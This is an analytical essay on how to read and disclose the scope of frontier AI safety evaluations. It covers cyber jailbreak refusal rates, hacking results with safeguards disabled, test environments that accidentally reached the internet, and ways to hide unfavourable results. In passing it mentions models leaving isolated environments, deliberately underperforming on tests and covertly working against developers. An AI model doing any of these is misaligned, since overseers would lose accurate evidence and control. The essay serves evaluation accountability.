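OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good model to practise on because several organisations have published results on its hacking risk. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The second and fifth checks are the useful ones here. The figure measures refusals, not hacking ability, and only on requests from OpenAI's own set. With those conditions added, the claim that Astra refuses more robustly than Sol is well supported. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% with Sol to 8.5% with Astra.

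The 91.5% figure is a rate per request, not the chance of stopping an attacker, who can send many requests. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who sent 20 would have an 83% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including monitoring across conversations. It also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk, so the same model can behave differently for two customers. A reader should check which kind of account a refusal figure applies to.

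Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* deals with ability instead. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, used three sets of tasks.

| Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy (finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware) | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | None solved | None solved |
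| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks that need planning and recovery from mistakes) | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges (narrow, well-defined tasks) | – | 20 of 22 solved at least once |

Astra did better than Sol on all three sets, so the title's claim that cyber capability rose sharply matches the report's coverage. But Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels don't match how difficult these two models find the tasks. Each group may have too few challenges to give stable percentages, or the labels may reflect what human experts find hard. Either way, a reader can't tell from a model's failure on the Elite challenges how close it is to solving them.

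"Solved at least once" is a different measure from a success rate. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task would solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Counting tasks solved at least once is right for a developer who wants to know whether a model has an ability, since a patient attacker can also try ten times, but it would exaggerate how reliable the model is.

The Elite result is compatible with OpenAI's decision to rate Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, because a model can reach that level in either of two ways. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Failing the hardest tasks in a set about unknown flaws is some evidence against the first, but much weaker evidence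 about the second, which the UK AI Security Institute tested more directly.

### The UK institute's December test

The AI Security Institute published its results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the hardest cyber range the institute has built so far. A cyber range is a simulated company network for a model to attack. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

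| Check | What a reader can establish |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The three models by name, with their cyber safeguards disabled |
| Risks | One risk, an unaided attack on one simulated company network |
| Access and time | Versions without cyber safeguards; 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing |
| Who chose | The institute built its recent ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre |
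| Claim and coverage | The models can break into a hardened network without human help, under the conditions of the test |

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) uses half of its two-sentence abstract to explain that the safeguards were off and that the results therefore don't reflect public use. Many people read only the abstract, so this is the best place for the condition most likely to mislead them if left out. The abstract does not cover how long the institute had the models or what it agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI presumably had to cooperate, because ordinary customers can't switch safeguards off.

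Two other conditions helped the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error was accidental, but UK AISI left defenders out by design. It had already acknowledged, in an account of its earlier ranges, that those ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts.

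The result still has some value despite both conditions. The absence of defenders narrows the claim to networks where nobody responds in time, which includes many real ones. The setup error matters little if the successful attacks would have worked without the extra access, but if they all depended on it, the institute tested a weaker network than it meant to. Logs of the attacks can help determine which is true, and rerunning the test with the error fixed would settle it.

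An evaluator could also use the phrase "every completed run" to hide failures, but it doesn't hide any here. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. Even if that run counted as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's success rate would be 92%. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a success rate of only 78% would still get that result in about one in 20 sets of 12 runs.

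The institute did not plant a way into the network, so if all three models had failed, readers couldn't have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable flaw. The two Astra models showed that a way in existed, at least with the head start, so Sol's failures are evidence about Sol.

Press coverage was mostly accurate, but headlines left out details. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest run. The article's summary mentions that the safeguards were off, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that the public product can break into companies within hours, which the test can't establish. Thesis9 is more careful, describing a big jump in ability but no proof that a user of the public version could get into a real company.

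The results cover only OpenAI's models, although the AI Security Institute expects to test other developers' models later. Until then, the results are not evidence that OpenAI's models are the most dangerous at hacking, or that a rival's are safer.

### When the version changes afterwards

A report can pass all five checks on the day it comes out and mislead readers a few weeks later. One example is UK AISI's report on its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The tests used an easier range, The Last Ones, with a 32-step attack that UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

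The institute then tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer checkpoint doubled the earlier score. It also solved a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, something no earlier model had done.

Both sets of results are correct, and both are about "Claude Mythos Preview", so a reader who knew only the name could cite either 30% or 60% as the model's success rate. The choice also affects comparisons with other models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which matches the earlier Mythos checkpoint but is well below the later one.

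The model may not have improved as much as the doubling suggests. The two checkpoints had nine successes between them in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time, so luck can't be ruled out. The second range is better evidence of improvement, because there the newer checkpoint did something no model had done before.

The institute handled this well by testing again and making clear that the checkpoint was new. Most evaluators can't count on being able to retest, particularly if their access ends when the model goes on sale. They could instead publish obsolescence criteria, such as "do not rely on these results after further training on security tasks." Readers could then check whether the results still applied, provided the developer disclosed any such training.

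### When the test differs from its description

None of the five checks can detect an error that the evaluator hasn't noticed. In 2026, four of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ran under conditions different from the ones the company had specified.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company intended the tests to stay within a simulation with no internet access, and told the model in its instructions that this was the setup. Its partner Irregular supplied the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments could reach the internet, and the tests reached real systems without either company knowing. The boundary was also incomplete because the instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

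| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest of the four cases took place |
| April | The earliest of the other three took place |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its own models had left an isolated test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic began to review its records and stopped all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identified three cases |
| 27 July | Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations, one of which it had not yet managed to reach by the 30th |
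| 30 July | Anthropic published its account of the three cases |
| August | Anthropic found the January case |
| September | Anthropic published the fourth case |

Anthropic published the first three cases six days after identifying them, which is fast for a company that also had to notify the organisations concerned. Finding them took far longer. At least three months passed between the earliest April case and publication, and at least seven between the January case and its disclosure. Anthropic started looking only after a competitor had reported a problem of its own.

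During those months, readers had no way to discover that the tests weren't offline. Even an outside evaluator with full access to Anthropic's instructions would have read that there was no connection. Only testing the connection or examining the network records would have revealed the mistake, and Anthropic lists both among the measures that could have caught it earlier. So when a report describes a test as isolated, a reader can reasonably ask how the evaluator confirmed it. A failed attempt to connect is much better evidence than an instruction telling the model it was offline.

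The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. It had set the boundary itself and, as Anthropic notes, deliberately allowed internet access. A reader could have questioned whether that choice was wise, which is impossible when the evaluator doesn't know what conditions it has set.

Anthropic found the fourth case late because of the scope of its first search. The July review covered 141,006 test runs in which the company believed a model could have obtained internet access. In September, Anthropic said the review had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records and had missed a set of them. The company found these records in August while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer examination, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious. The "three incidents" in July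 were those in the records Anthropic had searched, but most readers would have taken three to be the total that had occurred.

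## What a full disclosure of scope contains

An evaluator could spare readers most of this work by publishing a scope statement, a written account of what the evaluation covered, what it left out, who decided, when and why. Someone usually has these facts already, in a contract, a calendar or the test logs, so the statement need not be longer than a page or two.

In *Independent Evaluations* (March 2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) called the disclosure of an audit's scope and method "critical to enable comprehension, comparison, and credibility". AI audits had no agreed standards and differed in what they examined, so readers needed this information to compare them. The agency also cited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that wanted developers who test their own models to state publicly which dangerous abilities they look for, how they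 test for them and what they would do if they found one. A developer could satisfy that request without revealing what it had decided not to test, or when it made that decision.

### Eight fields

Later documents cover more of what a full disclosure would contain, although none was written as a scope statement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for what a developer should report about a chemical or biological benchmark. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should publish the assumptions behind their evaluations.

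In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, issued *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. It covers automated tests, which software can score, and builds on a US draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft's practices are voluntary, and its comment period ended on 31 March 2026.

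The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, issued a standard and checklist called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum.

| Field | What the evaluator writes | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The claim, and the models, versions, risks, conditions and effort behind it | *STREAM (ChemBio)*: exact version, safeguards, elicitation, number of questions |
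| Exclusions | What someone considered and left out, with reasons | The network's guide: "excluded aspects" of the ability under test |
| Decisions | Who proposed each choice, who made it and who could veto it | AEF-1: the evaluator's autonomy over scope, methods and presentation |
| Timing | The date of each choice | *STREAM (ChemBio)*: whether the pass marks came before or after the test |
| Changes | What changed after that date, and why | The network's guide: a record of each change and its effect |
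| Conflicts of interest | Money, jobs, shares and relationships | AEF-1: current jobs and shares |
| Withheld details | What kind of information is missing, why, and who has seen it | *STREAM (ChemBio)*: a statement from an independent party that has seen it |
| Expiry | The events or date after which readers should stop relying on the results | None; *STREAM (ChemBio)* comes nearest, with predictions of near-term performance |

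The existing rules cover technical facts much better than they cover who controlled the test. They also apply to a narrow range of evaluations. The network's guide leaves out red-teaming, human uplift studies, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. NIST's draft covers only automated benchmarks, though NIST expects to write guidelines for other types. An evaluator who red-teams a model's defences against hacking would therefore have to adapt rules written for other kinds of evaluation.

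### What the evaluation covered and left out

The coverage field should begin with the claim being evaluated. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and worries that talk of "auditing" them is premature. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators working inside the company try to verify or falsify them, though the proposal addresses only the risk that models might covertly work against their developers.

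*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a good guide to disclosing the facts behind a claim because it distinguishes a minimal answer from a useful one. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. For example, if a model took only part of a longer test, the minimum is to state how many questions it answered. Full credit also requires stating the length of the original test and how the evaluator chose the questions. An evaluator who picked the 40 easiest questions out of 200 could meet the minimum by reporting only that the model answered 40.

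The standard also counts only what is in the report itself, so OpenAI's system card couldn't make up for the missing model version in METR's GPT-5 report. A reader shouldn't need two documents to find out which model an evaluator tested.

Exclusions are harder to disclose because nobody can list everything they didn't test. A workable limit is to list whatever someone seriously considered testing but didn't, plus any untested risk in the developer's framework or the EU Code of Practice. Each entry needs a reason so that a regulator can judge whether more time would help. It would if the evaluators ran out of time, but probably not if no good test exists.

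Readers may also need to know what access the evaluator didn't have. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR published its review of the company's misalignment assessment five days later, so readers could easily have assumed that the review relied on this access. Jurkovic and colleagues prevented this mistake by explaining that they had begun the review under earlier terms and didn't have the new access.

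An exclusion may also rest on an assumption that the evaluator has never written down. Barnett and Thiergart identify three for tests of an existing model:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the safer proxy task can't do the dangerous one. This is false if there is another route to the same harm that doesn't require the proxy skill.
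- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability, or at least as much of it as the relevant attacker could.

They add seven more for forecasts about future models. One is that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability does for someone to notice them and stop.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the first three assumptions for human misuse, since experts can study what criminals and hostile states are likely to try. They are much more pessimistic about a model that acts on its own, which might find a method no human has considered or deliberately do badly on the test. They propose that outside experts review the justifications and that regulators be able to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They also think several of the assumptions can't be justified today, so adopting the whole proposal could stop much frontier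 development. But a developer can publish its assumptions without accepting that rule, which would give critics specific claims to dispute.

### Who made the choices

A list of participants doesn't show who was in charge. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and access to models. It also separates setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from contributing tasks within rules someone else set.

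Singapore and the United Kingdom led a joint test of AI agents in 2025. Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. There is no record of Kenya running any of the models. A report that only named Kenya as a participant would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

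Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects. Those that controlled their design but not their infrastructure were at most partially independent. The sample is too small and regional to establish a general rule, but this kind of dependence isn't limited to Africa. METR designs its own tests but still depends on developers for early access.

AEF-1 addresses this more directly than the other standards. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an independent evaluator needs at least open-ended queries to the model, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and autonomy over scope, methods and the presentation of results. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, calls for them to have full editorial control and to be open about their access and the broader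 terms of the evaluation.

A scope statement should name who proposed each important choice, who made it and who could veto it. The phrase "the evaluator had autonomy" could describe a firm that designed every test or one that accepted the developer's list without argument. Refusals are particularly informative, so if the evaluator asked for a test and the developer declined, the statement should include the refusal and the reason for it.

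Some evaluators already publish part of this information. In just a few lines of its note on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under an unpaid agreement and had ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible. It also disclosed there that METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

The contract is the natural place to settle these matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract cover access, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. It also warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could damage the assessment's credibility. The contract could also require both sides to publish a scope statement.

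### Why the dates matter

Suppose a developer has ten tests for a dangerous ability. A model with that ability has a 20% chance of scoring above the threshold for concern on each test, and the results are independent. The chance that it never scores above the threshold on all ten tests is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a developer that runs and reports all ten will catch it 89% of the time. If the developer instead picks three tests beforehand, the chance that the model is missed rises to 0.8³, or about 51%, and the developer will catch it 49% of the time.

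Now suppose the developer runs all ten tests, looks at the results and then picks three to publish. It can find three clean results unless the model trips at least eight of the tests, which happens about once in 13,000 cases. The developer can therefore give a dangerous model a clean report more than 99.99% of the time.

Readers can work out how much each report should reassure them. Suppose they initially think the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that a safe model never trips a test. If *q* is the chance that a dangerous model would produce the report, the chance that the model is dangerous, given the report, is *q* ÷ (*q* + 1).

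| Report | *q* | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clean results out of ten | 11% | 10% |
| Three clean results, from tests picked beforehand | 51% | 34% |
| Three clean results, picked from ten afterwards | Over 99.99% | 50% |

A full disclosure of scope includes when the developer chose the tests, because readers can't work this out from the results alone. Three clean results are moderately reassuring if the developer chose those tests before seeing any results, but readers learn almost nothing from them if it chose the tests afterwards.

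Assuming that the tests are independent overstates how often the full set would catch the model. Real tests share weaknesses, and a model that recognises one test may recognise them all. In the extreme case, where either every test catches the model or none does, ten tests catch it only 20% of the time, the same as one test. Neither running more tests nor choosing among them would then make a difference.

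A scope statement should list every test that anyone started, including abandoned ones, and give the date on which each was chosen. Evaluators rightly discard broken tests, but people tend to look harder for faults in a test that produced an unwelcome result. Even without dishonesty, discarding tests because of faults found this way has much the same effect as choosing which results to report.

For full credit under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a report must give the score ranges that would suggest a dangerous ability is present or absent, and disclose whether the evaluator set them before or after the test. In one of its sample answers, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a novice with a science degree, would be strong evidence against expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would be weak evidence of danger and would call for more tests. The 28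 criteria do not require a report to say when the developer chose the tests, so a developer could set score ranges for ten tests in advance and still choose which three to report after seeing the results.

The network's guide defines preregistration more broadly. Evaluators would document, review and approve their experiments, and draft the report, before starting to set up the model.

### Recording what changed

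Some changes are part of good testing. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator has to try different prompts and settings, which creates another opportunity to pick favourable results. To address this, the network's guide divides the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, roughly 70–80% for tuning the prompts and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, that might mean four for exploring, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score. The guide calls tuning and scoring on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

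The guide also tells evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings they tried and discarded. These records can run to hundreds of entries, and few readers would want them all. The public statement could give the number of settings tried, describe any change that substantially affected the result, and give the location of the full log.

The report can change as well as the test. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that after feedback from Anthropic they had made minor changes, mostly to wording, and hadn't changed any conclusions. Without that disclosure, readers who knew of Anthropic's right to veto the review would have had to guess how Anthropic had used it.

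### Conflicts of interest

AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, but its questions can miss important ones. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one checklist question is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

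Both situations have arisen. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist entry was still "No". A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's pilot with four companies, including OpenAI, and that report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's notes for the job talks, so METR seems to have volunteered information the checklist didn't require. METR deserves credit for that, but a standard shouldn't depend on voluntary disclosure.

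Other fields have better rules on conflicts of interest. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. American heart associations count ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion, and a panel member with such a tie can join the debate but not vote. In November 2026 OpenAI named the interpretability company Goodfire as an assessor. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from serving as an assessor. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

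Banning every such tie would be impractical when evaluators are so scarce and many of them have worked for a developer. Some ties are easy to prohibit. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company they are evaluating, and the forum's letter rules out payment that depends on the findings. For other ties, the statement should cover jobs, consulting, funding and shares over the past four years, any job talks under way, and major donors' stakes in AI companies. It should end with an open question about anything else a reader might consider relevant, because any fixed list will miss something.

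### What stays secret and when the results expire

This field can be brief because the earlier discussion of redactions applies here. It should cover what kind of information is missing, why, who has seen it, and whether the conclusions depend on it.

The last item can change how a reader treats the whole report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that they are largely trusting METR's judgement. METR also told them that much of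 the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* doesn't penalise a developer for withholding hazardous details if an independent body, such as a government institute, has seen them and provides a statement about them for the report. This works well for test questions about pathogens but less well for commercial secrets, since a government institute may have no particular expertise in judging whether a competitor would benefit from disclosure.

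The audit card study found that expiry is the field most often left blank in current practice. An expiry date alone is a poor guide because a model can change the next day or stay the same for a year. The obsolescence criteria described earlier work better, but a date is still useful in case outsiders find better ways to use an unchanged model.

### The 24 combinations again

The invented developer that tested five of 24 combinations announced that its model had "passed all tests". The table shows what a full statement might look like, with further invented details. K7 is the early checkpoint and K9 is the one the developer released.

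| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Claim: "K7 scored below our threshold for concern on five tests." Biology and cyberattacks without safeguards; biology, cyberattacks and manipulation with safeguards. No web or coding tools. Eight working days, ten attempts per task. |
| Exclusions | 19 combinations. All 12 on K9, which was not ready in time. On K7: three with tools, apart from loss of control, because the developer did not want to delay release; three on loss of control, for which neither side had a suitable test; and manipulation without safeguards, for lack of time. |
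| Decisions | The developer proposed and chose all five tests. The testing firm asked to add tools, and the developer declined. The developer could remove confidential details from the report but could not change its conclusions. |
| Timing | Risk areas: 12 January. Tests, checkpoint and thresholds: 2 March. Testing: 9–18 March. K9 ready: 25 March. Release: 7 April. |
| Changes | On 11 March the firm rewrote the instructions for the cyber tasks after K7 misread them in practice runs. It used separate tasks for the final score. Nobody changed a threshold or abandoned a test. |
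| Conflicts of interest | The developer paid a fixed fee, whatever the results. One of the firm's four testers worked for the developer until 2024. No tester holds its shares or is discussing a job there. |
| Withheld details | The test questions, because developers could train on them. A government institute has read them. The conclusions do not depend on any other unpublished information. |
| Expiry | After any further training, new tools or weaker safeguards, and in any case on 18 September. |

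The exclusions add up to 19 (12 + 3 + 3 + 1), so a reader can see that nothing is missing from the grid. The statement also shows that the firm wanted to test the model with tools, the way many customers will use it.

The most awkward problem is that the results expired before the release, which a reader can see only by comparing two fields. Developers usually produce a later checkpoint by training the model further, as happened with K9, so the results had expired by 25 March. The developer still announced them in April, though they no longer applied to the released product. It could have defended a narrower claim by rerunning the biology and cyber tests on K9 without safeguards. It probably had time, since K9 was ready 13 days before the release.

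A hospital or ministry that read the statement would know what to ask the developer next, but would not if it had read only "passed all tests." The statement does not mean that the model is dangerous. The five tests may have been excellent, and K9 may be no more capable than K7.

### Would developers and evaluators put up with it?

The easiest objection to answer is that full disclosure takes too much work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* aims to add little work beyond what a rigorous evaluation already involves. Its researchers wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Most of the entries in the table above would take minutes. The change log would take longer, and the network's guide doesn't specify which tasks an evaluator with few resources should put first. A small evaluator could reasonably publish the eight fields and keep a rough log.

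Box-ticking is a more serious worry, because a scope statement describes a test without improving it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a report can meet its standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed. A long form can also give false comfort. AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the conflict policy that medical journal editors use takes about one, according to Bak-Coleman. Despite the extra length, a truthful "No" still left a job negotiation undisclosed.

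Disclosure forms benefit from precise questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* replaced vague prompts, such as whether a report describes how its test was developed, with specific ones, such as what experience the question-writers had. Five people then scored two real reports with a draft of the standard, which led to clearer criteria. But precise questions are easier to answer narrowly, as AEF-1 shows, so a good form needs some open ones too.

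Developers may object most to exposing gaps in their testing. In comments that NTIA cited in 2024, the software industry group BSA argued that forcing companies to publish internal assessments would change their incentives and lead to "less thorough examinations that do not surface as many issues". This is plausible, because having to list every test it considered and rejected gives a developer a reason to consider fewer tests.

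The objection is weaker against a scope statement than against publishing a full internal assessment, because staff can still write candidly about what they found. Its strength also depends on who writes the list of possible exclusions. If every developer has to account for the same outside list of risks, such as the four in the EU Code, a company can't shorten its statement by thinking less about them. But a disclosure rule can't do much to stop a company from avoiding the search for unfamiliar risks.

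A developer could still withhold a gap in testing that would help an attacker, such as filters that nobody has tested in Welsh, until someone has run the missing tests.

### Who could check the statement

A false scope statement would be worse than none, because readers would stop asking questions about the scope. Three kinds of organization could check a scope statement, and they would catch different errors.

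| Who checks | What they can confirm | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | Its own access, time, payment, tests and refused requests | Tests that the developer ran privately and did not mention |
| An auditor with internal records | Unreported tests, and the dates on which staff made decisions | Decisions that nobody wrote down, and careful concealment |
| A regulator | Whatever it has the legal power to demand | Evaluations it has not heard of or lacks the staff to examine |

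The evaluator is the easiest party to have confirm the disclosure because it was present for the evaluation. It could sign the entries it knows to be true and mark the rest as the developer's own account. This would have confirmed most of the invented statement, including the refusal to test with tools. But the evaluator can't detect the selective reporting in the ten-test example if the developer ran all ten tests itself and hired the evaluator to repeat only the three with clean results.

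An auditor could detect it by comparing the statement with the developer's test logs, which requires roughly the second of the four assurance levels described earlier. However, the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, which weakens this check. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that companies select, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund assessors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also treats separating who pays from who evaluates as a main part of financial independence. Either arrangement would make an auditor's signature more credible, but it would first have to be set up.

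A regulator doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, and it wouldn't need to check every statement. If one statement in ten left out an unfavourable test, a regulator that checked 20 at random would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one omission, provided it could recognise omissions from the logs. The European Commission could use its power to demand documents for such checks. New York's new office could require the statements but would need technical staff to check them.

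Cotra's warning about premature auditing applies less to disclosures of scope than to judgements about risk. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, but anyone with the records can establish whether a developer chose its tests on 2 March or on 19 March, the day after it saw the results.
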